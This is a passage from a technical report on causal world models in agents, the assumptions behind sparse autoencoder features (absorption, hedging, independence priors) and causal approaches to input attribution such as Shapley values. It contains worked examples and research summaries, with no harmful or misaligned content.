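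A second theorem shows that if an imperfect agent's regret is small, the recovered model is approximately right, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. In the hospital example, a system with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between m = 0.25 and m = 0.32, and the observer's estimate of p would lie between 0.26 and 0.33. The observer could still detect the effect of vaccination, but might miss a much weaker effect. Richens and Everitt found the same relationship in 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

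The theorem applies only to an agent that performs well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. Most tests of classifiers don't check this, because they use data much like the training data. The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. If neither the training data nor anything else determines the direction of a causal arrow, no training method can guarantee that decisions depending on that direction will be correct.

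The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment on which its score depends. Richens and Everitt expected that later work could drop this assumption. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper that, according to its title, obtains the result "even under mediation", meaning when the decision does change that environment. Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt make a related argument for general-purpose agents in *General agents contain world models* (2025), and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

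The theorem doesn't show where in the network the causal model is. An observer recovers the model from what the agent would decide under many different interventions, so a lookup table listing the best decision for every intervention would also satisfy the theorem. One could calculate from the table that vaccination affects infection, but no single entry would represent that causal link. When Richens and Everitt write that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model, they mean that its policy contains the same information as the model. The network's hidden units need not correspond to the model's variables.

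In a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, the activations represent the board correctly, but the mechanisms are not a compact account of how the game works. Richens and Everitt cite the network as having an internal model of the world, because its activations contain the state of the board and changing them changes the predicted moves accordingly. Kumar and colleagues cite the same network as an example of fracture, because it updates the board with many rules for particular squares instead of the general rules of the game.

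## Checking what a sparse autoencoder assumes about the features it finds

A network's hidden units may not correspond to the variables in its data, so researchers often look for meaningful combinations of units instead. Their most common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, or *feature*, is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers name it after the inputs that activate it most strongly, such as text in Arabic.

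It is tempting to read a list of features as a list of separate causes. But the training method itself favours descriptions in which the features are independent, so their apparent separateness may come from the method and not from the data. The usual loss for an activation x is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

The columns of D are the features' directions, each of length one, and z contains their strengths. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each activation.

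### The prior behind the loss

In *Priors in Time* (2025), Lubana, Rager and colleagues interpret this loss as Bayesian inference, building on work on sparse coding from the 1990s. Suppose an activation is Dz plus normal noise of variance σ² in each dimension. Suppose also that, before anyone sees the activation, each strength has an exponential distribution with rate β, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule,

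$$-\log p(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Dz\|^2 + \beta \sum_k z_k + \text{constant}.$$

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the autoencoder's loss with λ = 2σ²β. For a fixed dictionary, the code with the lowest loss is therefore the most probable code under this prior. The penalty is a sum over features, so the prior is a product over features, and the features are independent under it.

Suppose two concepts each occur in 10% of texts, always together. Their joint probability is 0.1, so a description that uses the right distribution needs 3.3 bits to report the pair. A description that uses an independent prior gives the pair a probability of 0.01 and needs 6.6 bits. A dictionary can avoid the extra 3.3 bits by merging the two concepts into one feature.

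The prior is only a preference, so when just one code fits each activation well, the data determine how often features are active together. The prior has more influence when several codes fit about equally well, which is common because the dictionary usually has many more directions than the activations have dimensions.

### What a one-pass encoder cannot do

Even with the right prior and dictionary, the encoder can get the code wrong because it computes each feature's strength from the activation alone, without regard to which other features are active.

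Suppose feature 1 points along (1, 0), feature 2 along (0, 1) and feature 3 halfway between them, along (0.71, 0.71), and each can occur alone at any strength. The encoder's unit for feature 3 computes ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). This unit stays at zero for every strength of feature 1 only if w₁ ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0, and for every strength of feature 2 only if w₂ ≤ 0 as well. But under those conditions it is also zero when feature 3 occurs. The unit must therefore either miss feature 3 or sometimes fire for feature 1 or 2.

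Iterative sparse coding avoids this by repeating a small update:

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(z + \eta\big(2D^{\top}(x - Dz) - \lambda\big)\Big),$$

where η is the step size and x − Dz is the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained. For the activation (2, 0), feature 3 overlaps with the input at first. Once feature 1 has a strength close to 2, almost nothing remains to be explained and feature 3 falls to zero. This is explaining away, and it needs either repeated steps or a more powerful encoder.

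The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the encoder's code and the best code for the same input. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that this gap cannot be zero in a broad class of cases. In these cases, N concepts, at most K of them active at once (K ≥ 2), combine linearly into an activation with M dimensions, where K log(N/K) ≤ M < N. Under a standard condition on the concepts' directions, an ideal method can recover the concepts up to their signs. A one-pass encoder cannot recover all of them, because its N weighted sums vary in only M dimensions. The theorem does not establish how large the gap is.

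O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 concepts, three active at a time, in eight dimensions. They scored each method by the average correlation between each concept's true strength and the strength of the best-matching learned feature. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, iterative sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the autoencoder. When the true dictionary was supplied, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-pass encoder, and optimising each code separately scored higher still. The concepts were uncorrelated, so a prior that treats them as independent was appropriate, and the gap in scores with a known dictionary can be attributed to the encoder.

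They also trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They scored interpretability by having one copy of GPT-4o describe a feature and another use the description to predict which examples would activate it.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active features per token | Features that never fire | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
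| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring tiny values | None | About 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer reconstructed the activations better while using fewer active features. But nobody knows the true codes for GPT-2, so the table doesn't measure the amortisation gap directly. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the iterative method's low interpretability score to poor tuning. They didn't test TopK and other newer types of autoencoder, which may have a different gap.

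### Independence over time

A better encoder would not change the independent prior. For text, Lubana and colleagues state as a proposition that the codes at different positions are independent and identically distributed under the prior, because the sparsity terms add up over time. It follows that the number of active features has the same distribution at every position. Shuffling the tokens' activations would not change the loss, so the loss cannot favour a description that fits the surrounding text.

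They found that activations in two language models conflict with both assumptions.

- Intrinsic dimension, roughly how many numbers it takes to locate an activation among others from the same position, rose steadily through the text. In artificial data with unchanging statistics it stayed nearly constant. Later tokens therefore seem to need more features.
- The preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of an activation. Some of this is automatic. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's activations, 500 vectors would capture about 22% of a random vector. The correlations between activations also changed with position.

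Temporal Feature Analysis, a proposed replacement for the standard sparse autoencoder, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer computes the predictable part from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse code describes the novel part. The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel part, so the full codes can depend on each other across time.

On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the new method explained 73% of the variance for stories, 79% for web text and 75% for code, within a percentage point of the best standard autoencoder. Its two parts captured different information. The predictable codes had a similarity of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the slowly changing part of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard autoencoders. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events. In sentences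 such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predictable codes linked words according to the correct reading, while standard codes linked them according to the misleading one.

The predictable part changes slowly partly by construction, since it is an average over earlier tokens. The result on misleading sentences is harder to explain this way. But the novel part alone explained 64% to 66% of the variance and the predictable part alone only 11% to 17%, so most of the variance is still in the part with the independent prior. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this remaining independence is also an assumption.

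Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the one-pass encoder and change only the training loss. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content, such as the topic of a passage, and reward those features for being similar on adjacent tokens and different across unrelated texts. In a batch of N pairs of adjacent tokens, the added loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j} \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})},$$

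plus a mirror-image term with the two positions exchanged. Here z contains only the high-level features, and s is the cosine similarity between two codes. The comparison with other texts prevents the features from becoming constant.

On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using these features were significantly better than classifiers using standard features at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from. The two kinds of classifier were about equally good at identifying parts of speech. The improvement in identifying the question is less surprising than the improvement in identifying its subject, because training directly rewards similar codes for tokens from the same text. Temporal Feature Analysis learns what the context predicts, whereas this method assumes in advance that high-level content changes slowly, which would be wrong where the subject changes abruptly.

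Neither comparison isolates the effect of the prior, because both methods also change other things. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on images that comes closer. Its model divides each image patch's code into a smooth part that should agree with neighbouring patches and a local part that should contrast with them. The researchers compared this model with an identical one with the spatial penalty switched off, using synthetic images with known concepts. The penalty improved concept detection at every generator setting, by up to 6.9 percentage points.

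On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, the standard autoencoder's best feature for each kind of object reached 57.5% of the accuracy score of a trained classifier, while the alternative's reached 65.4%. But the standard autoencoder reconstructed the activations better. The share of variance it explained was higher by 0.11 for broad patterns and 0.37 for fine detail. Choosing between the two by reconstruction alone would therefore favor the standard autoencoder, even though its features are more fragmented.

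### Nested concepts and feature absorption

Some concepts imply others. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that sparse autoencoders handle such pairs badly even if each concept has its own direction.

One of their toy models has a parent concept that occurs in 25% of inputs and a child that occurs in 5%, only ever with the parent. The parent therefore occurs alone in 20% of inputs. Both concepts have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles. Two dictionaries reconstruct these inputs perfectly:

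| Dictionary | Strengths for parent alone | Strengths for parent and child | Average penalty (units of λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for each concept | 1 | 1 + 1 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.300 |
| Child feature also contains the parent's direction | 1 | 1.41 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.271 |

Training tends to produce the second dictionary because its loss is lower. Its parent feature does not activate when the child is present, so it misses a fifth of the parent's occurrences, which is called *feature absorption*. A penalty that reflected the real dependence would add nothing for the parent when the child was present. The first dictionary would then have a loss of 0.25, lower than the second's.

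Absorption also reverses the apparent relation between the concepts. The parent and child concepts have a correlation of 0.40, because the child never occurs without the parent. In the second dictionary, the two features never fire together, and their correlation is −0.11. Someone who built a dependency graph from these features would conclude that the concepts exclude each other.

Chanin and colleagues found a real case in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One feature fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared if they first took the "starts with S" direction out of the feature, so it came from that direction.

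To measure how common absorption is, they trained a classifier to recognise first letters from the activations and looked for words that it got right but every first-letter feature missed. They counted a missed word as absorption if one other feature had a dominant effect on the model's answer and pointed partly in the classifier's direction. The *absorption rate* is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the classifier got right. It was above zero in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it excludes words for which several features share the absorbed concept or the first-letter feature still fires weakly.

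### Narrow dictionaries and feature hedging

Making the dictionary smaller causes a different error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies what happens when there are fewer features than concepts. With the same parent and child but only one feature, a feature that points exactly along the parent's direction misses the child 5% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the feature's direction is about (0.97, 0.23), where the second number is the child's share. The best single feature therefore includes the child at about a quarter of the parent's weight, which agrees with what the researchers found in a trained autoencoder.

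*Feature hedging* can occur without one concept implying the other. If two concepts tend to occur together, the feature for one can absorb a little of the other, although a strong sparsity penalty may prevent this. If they tend to exclude each other, the feature for one acquires a negative component of the other, which the penalty doesn't remove.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the concepts | One implies the other | Any correlation |
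| Source | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |
| Effect | The general feature has gaps | A feature contains parts of other concepts |

To detect hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained autoencoder and continued training both the original and the enlarged version on the same text. If an old feature had been hedging, it should lose the part that a new feature now represents. The *hedging degree* is the average shift of the old features along the new directions, minus their shift along random directions. It was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it stayed above zero even with 65,536. In one trial, the existing feature that lost the most to a new feature for CSS style sheets was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to them.

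Random directions may be too easy a comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so old and new features could both move along those high-variance directions for reasons unrelated to hedging. The effect of width is better evidence of hedging than the failure to reach zero.

*Matryoshka* autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring small subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own. But each subset is a narrow dictionary, which makes hedging worse. Giving the smaller subsets less weight improved several benchmark scores over standard autoencoders and ordinary matryoshka ones, but did not eliminate absorption or hedging.

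### Concepts that form curved surfaces

In all the examples so far, each concept has a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines concepts whose values form a curve or a surface. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the days of the week lie around a loop, and those for years, temperatures and colours also form smooth shapes. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

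A sparse autoencoder can represent such a shape with a small fixed group of features that provide coordinates for the whole of it, or with features that each cover one region. The paper calls the first *capture* and the second *tiling*. If seven features each cover one day of the week, exactly one should be active at a time. But a prior that treats the features as independent, each active with probability 1/7, gives this outcome a probability of only 0.40. The remaining 0.60 is the probability that no feature is active or that several are.

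Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder and kept those that explained over 85% of the variance. All of these needed many more features to reconstruct a shape than the shape had dimensions, and the features overlapped in a mixture of coordinates and regions. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on one final digit and so recurred every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. These features help reconstruct a year, but they aren't separate causes of anything in the text.

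The paper also tries to find which features belong together, using a model from physics. With sᵢ equal to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, the *Ising model* is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The fields hᵢ account for how often each feature fires, and the couplings Jᵢⱼ account for direct dependence between pairs of features. Strongly positive couplings suggest capture, and strongly negative ones suggest tiling. In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings separated the groups well, while the angles between the features' directions did not. The method also found a group of features for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements when applied without labels.

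The test covers only nine features. A strong coupling is also ambiguous, because the two features may be fragments of one concept or separate concepts that are related in the data. Bhalla and colleagues regard this kind of grouping as a workaround until better methods exist.

### Discovery and the strong feature hypothesis

A feature can be useful without corresponding to a variable in the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend sparse autoencoders on these grounds in *Position*. They distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones, and argue that the best-known negative results concern acting on known concepts. For example, in 113 classification tasks, classifiers using an autoencoder's features did no better than those using the original activations. Another comparison found that prompting and fine-tuning worked better than autoencoders for making a model include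 a chosen concept in its answers.

Discovery starts with a question such as "What makes people click on a headline?" An autoencoder produces a list of candidate features, and a researcher looks for those that predict clicks. If "surprise" is one of them, people can label new headlines for surprise and test the hypothesis without using the autoencoder again. The feature only has to suggest the hypothesis, so gaps in it or traces of other concepts do limited harm. Peng and colleagues also cite studies that used features to find the concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes poetry. Such flaws matter more in those studies, because the features are part of the explanation. A missing feature also doesn't show that a concept is absent, since another feature may have absorbed it.

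The *strong feature hypothesis* holds that a network's activations consist entirely of features, each with its own direction and meaning, so that a complete dictionary would fully describe what the network represents. This is a much stronger claim than that the features are useful, and accurate reconstruction can't establish it. In the absorption example, two dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly but disagree about when the parent is present. Curved concepts challenge the hypothesis more directly, because their meaning lies in how a whole group of features is arranged. Lubana and colleagues add that treating concepts as directions one can manipulate independently implicitly assumes that the data come from causes that vary independently.

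Enough small features can approximate any curved surface, but the boundaries between them then depend on the size and sparsity of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. This objection does not refute the weaker claim that many concepts have a direction that one can find and use.

### Checks before reading features as separate causes

The experiments above suggest several tests. These tests are most informative when the labels for a concept come from people or a known rule rather than from the feature being tested.

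1. Train a simple classifier for the concept on the original activations, and inspect the cases that it gets right but the feature misses. Removing the other active features one at a time can show whether one of them has absorbed the concept.
2. Add features to the dictionary and continue training, alongside an unchanged copy. An old feature that shifts towards the new ones was probably hedging.
3. Keep the dictionary fixed and recompute the strengths iteratively. If a feature switches off because another accounts for the same activation, the one-pass encoder caused the false detection.
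4. Compare the dependence between two features with the dependence between the labels for their concepts. A difference in sign, as in the absorption example, means that the features give the wrong relation. Features that almost never fire together may also be pieces of one continuous concept.
5. Retrain from a different random start, and with a method that allows dependence between neighbouring tokens or patches. If individual features change but a group of them still covers the same range of inputs, the group is a better candidate for a variable than any of its members.

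## Attributing a prediction to inputs that depend on each other

Many explanations of a network use *input attribution*, which ignores the hidden units and assigns each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. A lender might use it to find out how much an applicant's age contributed to a credit score. The lender could change the age and see how the credit score changes, but income usually depends on age. The test could keep the applicant's income fixed, draw incomes from the whole population, draw them from people of the new age, or estimate what this applicant would earn at that age. These choices can give different attributions for the same network and applicant.

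### The network as a structural causal model

A *structural causal model* has an equation for each variable that computes its value from its parents in a causal graph and a background variable representing everything the graph omits. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the others unchanged. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats a feed-forward network as such a model. The forward pass supplies the equations, and substituting each layer's equations into the next layer's removes the hidden units, leaving the output as a function of the inputs alone.

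The inputs are roots of the activation graph. Chattopadhyay and colleagues add hidden common causes above them, so the inputs can be correlated but cannot cause one another. Setting one input then leaves the distribution of all the others unchanged. The *average causal effect* of setting input xᵢ to α is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \text{baseline}_i.$$

The baseline is the average of the first term over values of α spread evenly across the input's range. Computing that term exactly would require running the network on every training example for each α, so the method uses the second-order Taylor expansion already shown for two hidden units. The expansion is around the inputs' means, except that xᵢ is set to α. Because xᵢ is fixed, its variance and covariances are zero.

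The assumption about the inputs is reasonable for images. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike because the same object or lamp affects them both, but painting one patch an odd colour leaves the pixels around it unchanged.

Average causal effects describe the network, which may differ from the process that generated its data. In one experiment, only the first three entries of a long sequence determined its class. The trained recurrent network was 98.94% accurate, yet the third entry had an average causal effect of zero. A test on a million sequences confirmed this. Replacing the first entry with noise changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none.

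However, averaging over the other inputs can hide a dependence. If the output is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match, each coin has an average effect of zero, even though the output depends on both.

The assumption fails for age and income because age affects income through experience, which raises pay. The method still correctly describes how the score changes when someone types a different age into the lender's form, but not how it would change as the applicant grew older. The assumption also fails in recurrent networks whose output becomes their next input. Changing an early input then changes later ones, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues have to rerun the network on the training sequences to find out how.

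### Effects that pass through other inputs

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, allow for causal effects between inputs. Their example is a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role, where status affects education and both affect job role. For fairness, one might accept status affecting the prediction through education and job role, but not directly.

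Let Z be the inputs that xᵢ directly influences. Z* stands for the values they take when xᵢ is at a baseline x*, and Zₓ for the values they take when xᵢ = x. The two effects are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[\hat{y} \mid do(x, Z^*)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{y} \mid do(x^*, Z^*)],$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[\hat{y} \mid do(x^*, Z_x)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{y} \mid do(x^*, Z^*)].$$

Suppose that income is 0.5 × age plus noise, with both variables in standard units, and that the lender's score is income + 0.2 × age. Raising age from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of 0.2 and an indirect effect of 0.5 through income, so the score rises by 0.7 on average. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' method would give only the direct effect of 0.2.

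Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is true only if the inputs do not interact. If the score were age × income, the same change would raise it by 0.5 on average, but the direct and indirect effects would both be zero.

An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so Reddy and colleagues add them, following a causal graph that the user supplies. Each round of training has two phases. In the first, the added connections stay fixed and the rest of the network learns from the real inputs. In the second, the network receives only the inputs that have no parents in the graph and computes the others from them. All the weights are trained in this phase, with a penalty when the computed inputs differ from the real ones.

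The indirect effects therefore come partly from a model of the data that is added to the predictor. They also depend on the assumption that the inputs have no hidden common causes, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption is doubtful for status, education and job role, since where a person grew up could influence all three.

### One prediction and two pairs of Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. For a network, the players are the inputs, and a *value function* v(S) gives the expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. An input's Shapley value is the change in v when that input is revealed, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be revealed one at a time. These values add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output.

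The definition does not specify how to treat the unknown inputs. *Marginal* Shapley values draw them from their usual distribution, whatever the known inputs are. *Conditional* Shapley values draw them from their distribution given the known inputs:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second input. Suppose both inputs are standard normal variables with correlation 0.8, and we want to explain the output at the point (1, 1). Someone who knows only that X₂ = 1 expects X₁, and therefore the output, to be 0.8.

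| Known inputs | Marginal value function | Conditional value function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If X₁ comes first, it adds 1 and X₂ adds nothing, under either function. If X₂ comes first, the marginal function again gives everything to X₁, but the conditional function gives 0.8 to X₂ and leaves 0.2 for X₁. Averaging the two orders gives

$$\text{marginal: } (1,\; 0) \qquad \text{conditional: } \Big(\tfrac{1 + 0.2}{2},\; \tfrac{0 + 0.8}{2}\Big) = (0.6,\; 0.4).$$

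The marginal values depend only on how the function uses its inputs. They give x₂ a score of zero because changing it never changes the output. The conditional values credit an input if it helps predict the output, given how the inputs depend on each other in the data. An auditor who could see only X₂ would raise her estimate of the output from 0 to 0.8, so X₂ gets credit even though the function ignores it.

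### The dispute over the unknown inputs

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal values with a similar example, in which the two inputs are always equal. Lundberg and Lee, whose software package SHAP popularised Shapley values in machine learning, had proposed conditional values and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal values were the right quantity to use, and that efforts to estimate conditional values more accurately made the method worse.

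A feature of the real object is distinct from the number that a program receives for it. The two normally agree, but anyone can feed the program a different number. These numbers determine the output but don't affect one another, even when the real features do. Setting some of them therefore leaves the joint distribution of the rest unchanged, so the expected output under the intervention is exactly the marginal value function.

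On the other side, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an objection from Aas, Jullum and Løland that marginal values evaluate the model at points that never occur in the data. In the example above, the marginal method combines X₁ = 1 with a value of X₂ below −1 in 16% of draws, while only about 0.1% of cases with X₁ = 1 in the data have such a value. This does no harm in the example because the function doesn't depend on X₂, but training may not have constrained a real network's output at such points.

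At the hypothetical referral clinic from the start of the report, half the patients have both fever and cough, and half have neither. The probability of influenza is 0.6 for patients with both symptoms and 0.1 for patients with neither. The three networks below make identical, correct predictions for every patient at the clinic. The Shapley values are for a patient with both symptoms, with the value for fever listed first.

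| The network outputs 0.6 for | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, with or without cough | 0.25, 0 | 0.125, 0.125 |
| Cough, with or without fever | 0, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.125 |
| Fever and cough together only | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.125, 0.125 |

The marginal values differ only because of the outputs for patients with a single symptom, whom the clinic never sees, so they are arbitrary as an account of how the clinic's patients differ. But at the walk-in clinic, where single symptoms are common, only the third network would be right. Marginal values, unlike conditional values, can distinguish it from the first two.

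Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. They recommend marginal values for explaining a particular model, and conditional values when the model is only a means of studying the world.

Their first test uses a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result follows almost directly from algebra. In a linear model, the marginal value of a feature is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the score by exactly that amount. The test also changes each feature without changing the others, whereas a real applicant who earned more might also borrow less.

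The second test uses measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values spread credit over the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. Marginal values gave a similar benefit when the model itself spread weight over correlated genes, so some of the advantage of conditional values came from compensating for the sparse model.

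Conditional values can also reveal a proxy for an input left out of the model. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality without body mass index, and conditional values still attributed some of the prediction to the index because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. A lender could use the same check to see whether a model indirectly depends on a characteristic the lender deliberately left out.

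Practice is still divided between marginal and conditional Shapley values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, default to marginal values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values standard. It also notes that the conditional distributions are usually unknown and have to be approximated, so an approximation error can change the explanation even if the network stays the same.

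### Attribution with a known data graph

An attribution that is "true to the data" reflects the correlations in the data, not the data graph, because the conditional values depend only on the joint distribution, which different graphs can share. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) replaces conditioning on the known inputs with intervening on the real features, so v({2}) becomes the expected output under do(X₂ = 1). In the example with correlation 0.8, the result then depends on why the inputs are correlated.

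| Relation between the inputs | Causal Shapley values of X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂ | 1, 0 |
| X₂ → X₁ | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Hidden common cause | 1, 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0.6, 0.4 |

The conditional values therefore credit X₂ as a cause in two cases where changing it would not affect X₁. The marginal values omit its influence in the other two. Determining which row applies requires experiments or prior knowledge.

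Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of bicycle rentals. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values also attribute part of each prediction to the season, which influences temperature, so they reflect that 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December.

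Even when the graph is known, the division of credit is partly a convention. In the case X₂ → X₁, one could always reveal causes before their effects. X₂ then gets 0.8, and X₁ gets 0.2 for the part of its value that X₂ does not explain. This *asymmetric* version gives more credit to root causes, but it is unstable. For a network that outputs 1 if two fair coins differ and 0 if they match, each coin gets 0.25 when they differ. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 0.5, even though the coins and the network are the same.

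*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) computes the 0.8 and 0.2 faster. Ordinary integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up how much each input's movement changes the output. The causal version trains a second model to predict each input from its parents, then splits each input's movement into the part its parents explain, which it credits to them, and a remainder. In the example with X₂ → X₁ and a baseline of zero, X₁ moves by 1, of which X₂ explains 0.8 and 0.2 remains. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) similarly aims to separate each feature's own influence, including its effects through other features, from what it inherits from its causes.

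In a synthetic test, the input rankings from Michiels and colleagues' method matched the true causal effects about as well as causal Shapley values did, and took minutes to compute instead of hours. But both methods used the correct graph and the exact equations behind the data. In a more realistic test on cells stimulated with interferon-β, the method used only an approximate graph of gene regulation, yet it still ranked the regulators behind the response higher than integrated gradients and a SHAP variant did. The basic version follows indirect effects for only one step, so longer chains need an extension.

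### Searching for causes instead of scoring inputs

Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda (2025), in *A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, infer causal relations from the data instead of requiring a causal graph as input. For each unit in the last hidden layer, their method, CENNET, searches for a causal graph over the inputs and that unit. It keeps an input only if no set of other variables accounts for the input's correlation with the unit. It then scores the remaining inputs, alone and in combination, by how much they raise the probability of the unit's value, weighted by the unit's contribution to the output.

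For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, this rule would keep X₁ and drop X₂, which agrees with the marginal values. At the referral clinic, the rule has the same problem that determinism causes for faithfulness. Fever and cough are identical there, so each accounts for the other's correlation with any hidden unit. Neither meets the definition, although the network must be using at least one of them.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, start from a given causal model of the inputs and use Halpern and Pearl's definition of an *actual cause*. A set of inputs is an actual cause of a prediction if it meets three conditions:

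1. The inputs have these values, and the network makes this prediction.
2. Changing the inputs in the set would change the prediction, possibly with some other inputs held at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

When an input changes, the definition allows each of the others either to respond according to its equation or to stay fixed, in any combination. In Strobel and colleagues' example, a bank's network gives an applicant a default risk of 0.66, above the threshold of 0.5. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. Lowering the expenses reduces the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause.

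Removing only the negative cashflow leaves the risk above the threshold of 0.5, because in the causal model this also gives the applicant unsecured exposure. If the exposure stays at its actual value, the risk falls below the threshold, so negative cashflow is a cause too. High income is not a cause, because changing it leaves the risk high whichever other inputs stay fixed.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm calculates bounds on the network's output for whole groups of combinations, so it can accept or reject many at once. It finds every minimal cause and took at most three minutes per case on causal models with up to 28 variables. It requires yes-or-no variables and a correct causal model.

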